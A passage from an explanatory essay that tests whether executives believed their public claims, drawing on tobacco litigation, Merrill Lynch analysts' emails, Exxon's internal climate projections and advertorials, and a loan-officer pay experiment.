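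Kessler had direct evidence of what a few executives knew, including Cullman, but for most of the others she inferred it. According to the D.C. Circuit, a judge may infer that a senior official intended to deceive if the company's research repeatedly pointed to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive, people inside the company acknowledged it in memoranda, and the official then said the opposite in public. The judge may infer this even if nobody can show that the memoranda reached the official.

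That inference is reasonable for a cigarette company, where the safety of one product is the most important question for the business. Kessler thought it "absurd" that such senior people could have known nothing. The inference would be less safe at a bank like UBS, where departments disagreed about the same bonds.

The inference also allows for the possibility that some executives weren't lying. The D.C. Circuit held that the executives had at least shown reckless disregard for whether their statements were true, and that this was enough for fraud. An executive who suspected the statements were false and avoided the research reports would meet that standard, and one who had talked himself out of believing the evidence might too. Elsewhere in the ruling, the court stated outright that the companies knew their claims were false, but it traced that knowledge to named executives in only a few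 examples.

Wakeham came close to describing motivated belief in 1970, when he discussed the research body the industry had set up after the Frank Statement. "What is truth to one is false to another," he wrote, and he admitted that the companies were interested in evidence "which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. He could have written this out of cynicism or because he thought the other side was just as selective.

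By the 1990s, tobacco executives' public denials had become almost useless as evidence of what they believed. When asked in 1998 whether anyone had died from smoking, Geoffrey Bible, the chairman of Philip Morris, said he didn't know. He would have had strong legal reasons to give that answer whatever he thought.

Philip Morris executives of the 1970s therefore probably either knew that smoking caused disease or deliberately avoided finding out. The evidence doesn't justify saying the same of every cigarette executive in 1954.

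### What "addictive" meant

Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in a confidential 1963 memorandum that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General's committee was more cautious the next year, publicly describing smoking as "habituation" rather than addiction.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The industry later argued in court that "addictive" is ambiguous and that it had kept to an older, narrower definition. Someone who used the word only for drugs like heroin could have given the executives' answer sincerely.

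An investigator can get around this problem by asking what the companies thought about how hard it was to quit. In 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told the company's president that habit did not adequately explain smoking. In 1981 one of its executives wrote that the body "builds up a requirement" for cigarettes. Several industry lawyers were dismayed that he had published this, but none disagreed with it. Four years later, researchers told the company's top management that most smokers wished they did not smoke.

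In a 1982 press release, the Tobacco Institute likened smokers' attachment to cigarettes to an attachment to tennis, jogging or hamburgers. In 1997, Philip Morris's chief executive compared it to his own liking for Gummi Bears, which he said he disliked going without. Industry representatives also testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor dependence, so their denials can't be defended as relying on a narrow definition of "addiction".

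Philip Morris's research plans are more ambiguous. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the company proposed testing how acceptable 150 volunteers would find cigarettes based on the Marlboro, with less tar, removed by filtration, and more nicotine, added as a nicotine salt. The company evidently thought nicotine mattered to its customers, but it may not have thought they were addicted, just as people can study the sugar in soft drinks without thinking their customers are addicts.

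### The industry's defence

When Kessler ruled against them, Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said that neither the law nor the evidence supported her decision (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). In 2010 the companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that nobody had even alleged that a particular individual said something he believed to be false, and that the industry's statements were opinions in a continuing scientific dispute. Altria (2010) argued more narrowly that the government had not identified any specific person at Altria who intended to defraud.

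The companies had a point, because the D.C. Circuit also doubted that a court can add together what different employees know and call the total a company's intent to deceive. The circuit court looked instead to the people who made, ordered or approved each statement. But Kessler had made a finding about an individual, Cullman, when she compared his interview with what Wakeham had told him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. That does not mean the Court endorsed the ruling.

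The "unproven" defence is strongest for secondhand smoke, on which Kessler found no scientific consensus until 1986. The D.C. Circuit replied that the question was whether the companies knew, not whether other people did. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper that found airway damage in nonsmokers exposed to smoke. He found little to criticise and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging".

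The companies also argued that the public already knew smoking was dangerous, so their denials could not have misled a reasonable person. The court answered that a false statement about something important to buyers can be fraudulent whether or not they believe it. Polls also count against the claim that the public already knew. In January 1954 only 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know.

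The two defences are hard to reconcile as evidence of what the companies believed. If the danger was so obvious that every smoker knew about it, cigarette makers presumably knew too. To maintain both defences, the companies would have to say that the public had accepted a theory they themselves sincerely considered unproven.

The second defence fails most clearly for "light" cigarettes. Smokers who switch to a low-tar brand tend to puff harder or more often, or cover the ventilation holes in the filter, until they get their usual dose of nicotine, and so they take in more tar. British American Tobacco's researchers wrote in 1978 that most habitual smokers compensated in this way. Farone testified that his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to keep the company from publicly acknowledging the effect. For some time, the companies understood it better than regulators or public health researchers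 did, while selling these brands to smokers worried about their health.

Tobacco insiders had a smaller information advantage on lung cancer, because medical journals had published much of the evidence. Mortgage bankers likewise had a larger advantage on their own loans than on house prices.

### Why lawyers steered the research

Company lawyers strongly influenced what the industry's scientists studied. In a passage that Mooney quotes at length in *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler wrote that the lawyers told scientists which research to undertake and which to avoid, and vetted scientific papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* argues that a company genuinely unconvinced by the case against smoking should not have worried that new research would help its opponents.

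That argument is a little too strong. Suppose a reassuring study would be worth $10 million in sales to a company, and a damaging one would cost it $90 million in lawsuits. If p is the company's estimate of the probability that the study will find harm, paying for the study makes sense only if

10 × (1 − p) > 90 × p, or p < 0.1.

A company that put the chance of a damaging result at 20 per cent would think its product was probably safe, but it would still refuse the study because it would expect to lose $10 million on average. A cautious lawyer might object even to a study of a harmless product, since some such studies find harm by chance and the other side's lawyers will quote them.

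Steering research is good evidence that a company was not confident, but it does not show that the company thought its product was deadly. It is also better evidence about the lawyers than about the executives who employed them.

The industry's use of its research money makes the innocent explanation less likely. Clarence Cook Little, the first scientific chairman of its joint research committee, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. The committee did not fund epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and Little refused to fund animal experiments. In a 1989 survey of scientists who received grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. The successor also paid for "special projects" to produce favourable results and expert witnesses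 for lawsuits.

These choices are hard to reconcile with the Frank Statement's promise of research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They fit wilful blindness well, because the companies suspected what the research would find. On secondhand smoke, they noted in their own documents that they lacked "objective science" supporting their position and that in-house studies might go against them. They then created a research centre that made the work look independent.

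### Who chose the documents

Someone usually has a reason for making a private document public. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) reports that a few thousand tobacco documents were leaked in 1994 to a researcher who campaigned against smoking. Millions more followed from 1998, under a settlement between the industry and 46 states. By then, lawyers for Connecticut had assembled 116 documents under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations", and later comparisons of the industry's public and private words have drawn on that collection. Because the lawyers were collecting evidence of misrepresentation, the documents they chose are unlikely to include much evidence of sincerity.

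A large archive makes this problem worse. Suppose an honest company has five million documents, and in one of every 10,000 an employee makes a careless remark that sounds like a confession. A lawyer who searched them all could find 500 such remarks. We therefore can't infer much from an email like the Citigroup trader's about praying until we know how many emails somebody searched to find it.

The surviving documents can also be skewed in the company's favour. Eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" broke a court order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Kessler fined the company $2.75 million and barred all eleven from testifying. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* notes that companies still withhold other papers by claiming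 legal privilege. Employees also become careful about what they write. One industry lawyer described a "mental copy rule" of assuming that anything you wrote would end up on the front page of the local newspaper. The absence of frank memos from the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that executives had no doubts.

The tobacco record is harder than most to dismiss as selective quotation. The damaging documents come from several companies over several decades, and many were part of scientists' ordinary work. The companies also had about five weeks of the trial to present their own case, and a strong motive to produce any private memo in which an executive explained why he thought cigarettes were safe. On appeal, they did not dispute the accuracy of the findings about what they knew of secondhand smoke.

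The University of California, San Francisco keeps the documents permanently in a public archive, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016), so anyone can now look for more evidence on either side. A researcher could avoid relying on the lawyers' selection by drawing a random sample of executives' letters about health and counting how many expressed belief, doubt or neither.

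### Analysts who disparaged the shares they recommended

Private documents also exposed disbelief during the dot-com bubble. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, the Attorney General of New York, released emails from analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, who had recommended internet companies' shares to the public. Merrill graded shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), with one grade for the next 12 months and another for the longer term. According to an affidavit from Spitzer's office, the bank's internet analysts, led by Henry Blodget, gave no 4s or 5s between spring 1999 and autumn 2001.

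The analysts' emails were harsher than their public ratings. In June 2000 Blodget described the web portal Excite@Home as "such a piece of crap" while Merrill graded its shares 2 and 1. In October he called InfoSpace, an internet services company, a "piece of junk" while its shares had the top grade on both scales. When an investor asked him in January 2001 what was so interesting about the search company GoTo.com except banking fees, he replied, "nothin".

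The reference to fees points to a motive. Merrill's investment bankers earned fees by arranging share sales and mergers for the kind of companies its analysts graded, and a bad grade could drive a client away. In one email, Blodget threatened that his group would start grading shares as it saw them unless it got clearer instructions about sensitive banking clients. This suggests that it was not already doing so.

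This evidence is more direct than most of the tobacco record because the same person made both the private and the public judgement at about the same time.

Merrill at first said that Spitzer had taken the emails out of context. In May 2002 it agreed to pay $100 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The following year Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the charges. An analyst might think a company is badly run and still expect its shares to rise, so a rude email about a company doesn't always contradict a good rating. That excuse is hard to accept for a share with the highest rating, particularly when the analyst could think of nothing interesting about another company he covered.

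The emails are limited evidence of what the analysts believed during the bubble, because all three remarks came after the Nasdaq index, which contained many internet companies, peaked in March 2000. The analysts may have believed in internet shares while prices were rising and kept recommending them after they stopped believing. Blodget, by his own account, lost a lot of his own money on technology shares in the crash. If so, he was probably sincere about the industry's prospects in early 2000 but insincere about InfoSpace by that October.

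## Compare a company's forecasts and plans with its public claims: Exxon and climate change

In 1982 the American oil company Exxon sent its managers a briefing on the greenhouse effect, the warming that occurs when carbon dioxide from burning fuel traps heat. It included a graph of future temperatures that Exxon's own scientists had produced as part of the corporate planning department's forecasting. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) contrasts forecasts like this one with the company's public statements. In 1999, for example, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

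A forecast is better evidence than a single memo like the Citigroup trader's email about praying. It gives a number and a date, so anyone can later check whether it was right. Companies also make forecasts for their own use, so planners who falsified a temperature forecast would mislead only their managers. Researchers can collect every known forecast on a subject, which leaves less room for selective quotation.

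Exxon had other reasons for studying the climate. A 1978 memo noted the "great public relations value" of the research, and a 1982 letter said the work gave the company the credentials to speak with authority. But neither motive would have led its scientists to exaggerate the warming.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 research publications by scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999. They found 16 projections of future temperature in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five publications from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research.

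The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 or the end of the projection. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

They ran this test in two ways. The simpler one compared warming per decade. But a good model can give the wrong temperature if its users guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn, so the second test compared warming with the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Where a projection gave only carbon dioxide levels, they calculated the extra heat, in watts per square metre, as

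ΔF = 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ / starting CO₂),

and converted the projected warming, ΔT, into the amount implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

In the 1982 graph, the planet is 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than with 450. The extra heat is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or 1.54 watts per square metre, so the graph implies roughly 3.7 × 1.3 / 1.54 = 3.1°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

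On the simpler test, 10 of the 16 projections passed (63 per cent). But some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed (83 per cent). On the second test, 75 per cent passed by either count. Supran and colleagues therefore report that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of someone who had forecast no warming at all:

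skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection / typical error of the no-warming forecast).

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than the no-warming forecast scores below zero.

The 1982 graph scored 82 per cent for warming over time, so its errors were about 18 per cent as large as those of the no-warming forecast. If the temperature had risen steadily by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.236°C per decade would have had the same score, because 1 − 0.036/0.20 = 0.82. The graph still narrowly failed the simpler test, which is harder to pass when a projection has no stated margin of error.

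The same graph scored only 37 per cent once the researchers allowed for the extra heat. Its implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide was much too high, but its figure for the extra heat was too low, and the two errors partly cancelled out to give close to the right temperature. Later projections did better, and one from 1985 scored 99 per cent for warming over time and 89 per cent after allowing for the extra heat. The earliest, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored −22 per cent and −49 per cent on the same two measures.

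On average, the company's projections were about as good as those of outside scientists.

| | Exxon and ExxonMobil | Academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16, from 1977 to 2003 | 18, from 1970 to 2007 |
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, allowing for heat | 67% | 69% |

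Two projections appear in both columns, but removing them makes almost no difference.

### What Raymond could have known

The accuracy of these forecasts up to 2019 shows that the company's scientists were good at their work, but not what Raymond knew in 1999, when nobody had the later temperatures. The comparison with outside scientists is more relevant to his sincerity, because it means people inside the company understood the subject about as well as anyone did. The company's projections also had an average margin of error of about 21 per cent, small enough to rule out zero human-caused warming.

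One of their predictions had already come true. Between 1979 and 1985, ten internal reports and one research publication estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural changes in temperature. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said that scientists had detected a human effect. ExxonMobil still wrote, in a 2000 report with a preface by Raymond, that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

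Supran and Oreskes have a stake in this subject, since both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped pay for the study, also finances support for litigation against Exxon, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* (Matthews and Eaton, 2023). But the projections and the temperature records are public, so a sceptical reader can redo the scoring.

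### Comparing research with advertisements

In an earlier paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), Supran and Oreskes compared what the company wrote for different audiences. They read 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from The New York Times. They coded each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. The percentages below exclude documents that took no position.

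| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and industry reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 per cent) expressed doubt. One from 2000 used temperature data from the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this "very misleading".

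The figure for internal documents depends heavily on which doubts Supran and Oreskes counted. They did not count doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about whether humans were the cause in documents from 1995 or earlier, because scientists could reasonably hold such doubts then. All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report. If those doubts are counted, only 17 per cent of the internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without doubting it, 61 per cent both acknowledge and doubt it, and 22 per cent only doubt it.

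The allowance is defensible. A typical early memo said that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet but that nobody could yet detect the warming, which was a fair summary of the science. Still, "80 per cent acknowledged it" overstates the certainty in these memos.

The 83 per cent for research publications mostly reflects the views of one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, and his co-authors, who wrote 52 of the 72 publications. It also counts papers that merely assume that emissions cause warming, such as studies of how to store carbon dioxide.

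ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the coders knew what the study was testing and had already made up their minds. Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf's criticism is fair, and coders who didn't know where each document came from would have been better. But bias in borderline cases could hardly turn a small difference into one between 83 and 12 per cent. Supran and Oreskes also say the company has not disputed how they coded any particular document.

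Neuendorf's objection that the study mixed up two companies is more serious. Exxon and Mobil were separate until 1999. Mobil ran the advertorials before then, but most of the internal documents were Exxon's. A Mobil advertisement can't show that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made the same objection in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020).

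Supran and Oreskes answered by examining more advertisements and looking separately at ExxonMobil, the merged company. From 2000 to 2004, it ran 16 advertorials that took a position on whether humans were warming the planet, and 12 of them expressed doubt. In the same years, its scientists were publishing research that assumed that humans were causing warming.

*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) also gives evidence of what Mobil knew. It quotes a 1983 Mobil report which said that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, though the report noted considerable uncertainty about how severe the effects would be. In 1995 Mobil helped to write an industry primer which concluded that the theories of climate contrarians "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account. That conclusion is hard to reconcile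 with Mobil's claim, in an advertorial two years later, that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in warming the planet.

### The company's reply to "Exxon knew"

Exxon's critics often summarise this evidence as "Exxon knew". ExxonMobil has replied that it never suppressed climate research and that its accusers "deliberately cherry-picked" statements from its files. It published a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and invited people to read the internal documents.

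Exxon is accused of telling the public to doubt something its own scientists accepted. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not hide its science. Its researchers published in journals, and Kheshgi helped to write parts of the IPCC's reports. Exxon's scientists had little or no advantage over outside climate scientists, which makes the case different from that of a bank with due diligence reports that investors never saw.

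Publishing research openly doesn't answer that accusation. Judging by their citations, the peer-reviewed articles probably had tens to hundreds of readers each, whereas millions of people read the newspapers that carried the advertorials. A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The writer may have thought the uncertainty was real, but an honest account would also have included what the scientists were fairly sure of.

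Researchers could analyse only 32 internal documents, whereas Exxon gave New York's attorney general millions of pages, so the 32 may not be representative. But the company would have had a strong motive to publish any internal forecast of little or no warming.

### Whether the executives believed their scientists

Exxon's scientists told its leaders early about the danger of climate change. One of them, James Black, briefed the management committee in 1977, and a 1982 briefing circulated widely among managers. But these briefings don't prove that the leaders and managers believed the scientists.

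The evidence on Raymond's private views is thin. Frank Sprow, Exxon's head of corporate research in the late 1980s, told the Wall Street Journal that he and Raymond accepted that the climate was changing but questioned how far humans were responsible and how serious and rapid the effects would be. Sprow was speaking many years later, and he had reason to present them both as honest doubters. In 1988 he had written in a memo that further greenhouse research should protect the value of Exxon's oil, gas and coal, and he said the company adopted this as policy.

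Matthews and Eaton found more on Rex Tillerson, who succeeded Raymond in 2006. They read summaries of internal documents that New York's attorney general had obtained. In these, Tillerson called the IPCC's worst-case scenario, warming of more than 4°C by 2100, "not credible". In April 2015 he told the board that the international target of 2°C was "something magical" and asked why 2.5°C was not good enough.

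These remarks concern different claims, and an executive could doubt some of them without doubting the rest.

| Claim | Company scientists | Raymond | Tillerson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels warms the planet | Accepted it in every projection | Said publicly in 2002 that nobody had demonstrated the link | Said publicly in 2012 that rising emissions would have "a warming impact" |
| Models can usefully predict how much | Made such predictions from 1977 | Called the models "unproven" in public | Called the models "not competent" in public; asked a researcher in 2015 how well they handled volcanoes and forest fires |
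| The effects will be serious | Divided: of 17 internal documents with a position, 6 acknowledged serious effects and 8 both acknowledged and doubted them | Questioned it in private, according to Sprow | Dismissed the worst case in private |

On the first two claims, the leaders' doubts conflict most with the scientists' work. On the third, even the early internal documents were uncertain. Tillerson's remark about 2.5°C is mainly a judgement about whether a stricter target is worth the cost, which climate models cannot settle.

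Tillerson's private words are some evidence that he was a sincere sceptic. If he had agreed with the scientists, he might have admitted it to a colleague, as people in the tobacco industry did. But Matthews and Eaton saw only summaries of the documents that Exxon's lawyers considered most significant, and a chief executive may argue for the company's position even among his own staff. Some of his comments are also weak evidence of what he believed. In 2011, for example, he wanted the words "weather extremes and storms" removed from a draft disclosure because, according to his chief of staff, mentioning a possible link might give the idea more credibility than he would like. He could have wanted that whether or not he thought the link was real.

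His question about whether volcanoes and forest fires were a major or minor source of uncertainty in the models is better evidence. It suggests that he was unsure how far to trust the models, although he could also have been looking for arguments to use in public. He was also unlikely to be wilfully blind, since he received regular updates on the science and asked for more.

The most plausible reading is that Tillerson's doubts about the more alarming climate forecasts were sincere but motivated, and that he might have doubted them less if they had been good for oil. An investigator could test this by looking at how he treated other long-range forecasts. Exxon's annual energy outlook looked decades ahead and also relied on uncertain assumptions about population, technology and prices. If Tillerson questioned the climate models closely but accepted forecasts of rising oil demand with little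 argument, that would be evidence of bias.

If Raymond and Tillerson were both sincere, "Exxon knew" would be true of company scientists such as Black and Kheshgi but not of the two chief executives. Their sincerity would not excuse everything they said. In 2002 Raymond said "We in ExxonMobil do not believe" that anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. The year before, Kheshgi had co-authored an IPCC summary that attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. Even if Raymond was describing his own opinion accurately, he was misrepresenting the opinion of Kheshgi, the company's main climate scientist.

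After Tillerson took over, the gap between Exxon's public and private statements reversed. Michigan Public (2023) reported that executives continued to raise doubts internally after the company had publicly conceded that fossil fuels contribute to warming. By then the company could gain from sounding concerned, since the Royal Society had criticised it in 2006 for spreading misleading views. Its public acceptance in these years may have been less sincere than its leaders' private doubts.

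Darren Woods, who became chief executive in 2017, told the Journal that the documents seemed bad "when taken out of context" and that the colleagues he had worked with were "people of good intent". He may be right about their intentions, but that does not show that they judged the evidence fairly, because people who hold motivated beliefs usually have good intentions too.

### What investment plans can add

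A company's investments can reveal beliefs that its executives never write down. Suppose an oil company raises the deck of a new offshore platform by half a metre to allow for higher seas. If it is also telling governments that climate science is too uncertain to act on, its own decision to act on that science contradicts its public claim.

Such a plan would not show that the company was sure of anything. If raising the deck costs $2 million, and a rising sea would otherwise cause $100 million of damage, the extra height is worth buying when

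probability × 100 > 2,

which means whenever the engineers think the chance of that damage is above 2 per cent. They might think it very unlikely and still raise the deck. They might also do so because an insurer or regulator requires it. And seas can rise whatever the cause, so the design would not reveal whether the engineers blamed fossil fuels.

An investigator would need the design documents to see what sea level the engineers assumed and why, and would need to know whether the executive who approved the company's advertisements had seen those documents. A low deck would be weak evidence that the designers doubted the sea would rise, because a platform that will close in 15 years may need little extra height even if they expect the sea to keep rising for centuries.

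In 2023 Exxon planned to invest up to $25 billion a year through 2027, mostly in oil and gas. It planned to spend an average of about $3.4 billion a year on cutting its own and other companies' emissions and on businesses such as biofuels and lithium. These plans suggest that Exxon expected people to keep buying oil, but they do not show that it thought warming would be harmless. An executive who expected serious harm might still drill if he thought governments would do little to prevent it.

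Twenty-four of the documents that Supran and Oreskes analysed mention the risk that climate limits would leave fossil fuels unusable, but none of the advertorials do. An internal study from 1979 concluded that preventing significant climate change might mean leaving coal, and possibly other fuels, largely unused.

New York's attorney general accused Exxon of misleading investors about how climate regulation would affect its business, and at one point alleged that the company's accounting for climate risk "may be a sham". After a trial in 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove its case. He added that he was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The case was about what Exxon told investors, so the ruling does not settle whether its advertisements misled the public about the science.

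### Where the lawsuits stand

In late 2026 many of the lawsuits over these claims depended on a pending US Supreme Court ruling. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 over the effects of climate change, and the companies asked the Court to block the suit (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*). The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Drugmand reported that some of them seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, 2026), but Ford considered the outcome uncertain (*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, 2026). The Court had apparently not ruled by early December.

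The Supreme Court's decision in Boulder's suit against oil companies could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Even a ruling for Boulder would not establish that any executive lied, because the Court is considering only whether the suit can proceed.

Other cases have continued in the meantime. Multnomah County, Oregon, is suing Exxon and other defendants for more than $51 billion, and its claims include fraud. On 2 November 2026 a judge in Oregon denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss the suit, according to Multnomah County (2026). Two Native American tribes in Washington state have a trial date of February 2028 for their cases against Exxon, Chevron and other companies, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

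The Massachusetts attorney general's case may reveal more about what executives privately believed. In October 2026, Kusnetz reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state's court filings included previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. The state chose which documents to file, so they may include little evidence of sincere doubt.

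## Check whether the reward produced the belief

Even if Rex Tillerson sincerely doubted the more alarming climate forecasts, oil money may not have caused his doubts. He could have distrusted long-range models before he worked for Exxon. Similarly, the securitization managers' house purchases suggest that most of them did not expect a crash, but their bonuses are only one possible reason why.

People who already expected house prices to rise may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, because they would have expected larger bonuses from selling mortgage bonds than doubters did. Employers can strengthen this effect. Bénabou cites a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it. High pay could therefore fill a firm with optimists without changing anyone's beliefs.

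The managers may also have extrapolated from past prices. Cheng and colleagues note that house prices across 20 American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, and anyone who expected that trend to continue would have been optimistic, whatever their job. Or the managers may have relied on bad information that everyone in the business shared. The CDO analysts at UBS used market data that contained no nationwide fall in prices, and anyone using those data could have made the same mistake, regardless of salary.

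These causes predict different patterns.

| Cause | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Selection of optimists | Recruits are more optimistic than their classmates before they start, and stay that way after they leave |
| Extrapolation | Everyone who watched the same prices is optimistic, most of all where prices rose fastest, and a fall in prices changes their minds |
| Shared bad information | Everyone who uses the same data makes the same mistake, whatever their pay, and better data correct it |
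| Reward | Beliefs shift when pay shifts, people who gain from opposite outcomes err in opposite directions, and good news counts for more than bad |

Suppose a researcher asks new recruits to a mortgage desk how likely it is that house prices will hold up for three years, and puts the same question to classmates who joined other industries. Before starting work, the recruits say 70 per cent and the classmates 60. A year later they say 85 and 68. The original gap of 10 points is selection. The classmates' rise of 8 points reflects what everyone could see happening to prices. The recruits' beliefs rose by 15 points, so the job added

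(85 − 70) − (68 − 60) = 7 points.

Even those 7 points might come from the desk's data rather than its bonuses. The researcher could check by also asking people who earn a fixed salary for maintaining the desk's computer models.

Cheng and colleagues had no record of what the managers believed before they joined the industry. They compared the managers with equity analysts, who had also chosen finance. This accounts for the possibility that finance attracts optimists, but not that mortgage work attracts people who are optimistic about houses. The analysts had also lived through the housing boom, so merely expecting past price rises to continue does not easily explain why the managers bought more, unless watching house prices all day made the trend more persuasive. Sell-side managers did worse with their homes than buy-side managers, which fits the reward explanation, but much of that gap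 came from the most valuable homes.

Professional investors seem to treat good news and bad news differently. Bénabou describes a 2010 study in which Choi and Lou measured mutual fund managers' confidence by how far their trades departed from the market index. Managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, but not noticeably less actively after a bad year. If they had simply extrapolated from their own results, they would have cut back after the bad year. But people may flatter themselves in this way even when nobody pays them to.

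### Loan officers whose pay changed

An experiment can rule out selection because the researcher decides who gets which reward. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited about 200 loan officers from banks in India. The typical participant was 35 and had ten years' experience. In sessions of about an hour, each officer judged six real applications for small-business loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Borrowers had repaid four of the loans and defaulted on one, and the bank had rejected the sixth application.

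The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session. The table shows the payments in rupees (20 rupees was about 45 US cents) and the officers' average decisions and ratings. The results leave out sessions in which the researchers delayed payment or gave officers money that they could lose.

| Scheme | Approves, borrower repays | Approves, borrower defaults | Declines | Applications approved | Defaulting loans declined | Average rating out of 100 |
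|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% | 70.8 |
| Strict | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% | 74.0 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% | 72.5 |

An officer who cared only about money would approve a baseline loan if he thought the chance of repayment was above one-half, because 20 × ½ equals the 10 rupees he would get for declining. Under the strict scheme, he would need a chance above two-thirds, assuming he really had to pay the penalty. Under the volume scheme, he would approve everything. The actual officers did not approve everything, but volume pay raised their approval rate by about 8 percentage points after the usual adjustments.

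The ratings are the study's closest measure of private beliefs. Cole and colleagues reminded the officers that ratings did not affect their pay and that the staff running the sessions never reviewed them. After adjusting for officers' age, rank and similar characteristics, they found that volume pay raised ratings by 0.145 of a standard deviation, or about 2.3 points, a result that is statistically significant only by a loose standard. When they compared each officer's ratings under different schemes and allowed for differences between the files, the estimate fell to 0.006 of a standard deviation, or about a tenth of a point, with a margin of error from roughly −1.1 to +1.3 points.

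Cole and colleagues overstate this finding. The abstract of a 2013 draft says that officers on permissive pay rated loans "significantly less risky" than the same loans were rated under stricter pay. The introduction to the article says volume pay inflated ratings by as much as 0.3 of a standard deviation, about twice the largest effect in the article's main results on ratings.

Even the larger estimate has several possible explanations. Officers on volume pay may have looked less carefully and noticed fewer problems. They may have worried about looking foolish if they approved a loan they had rated badly. Or they may have convinced themselves that the loans were better. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

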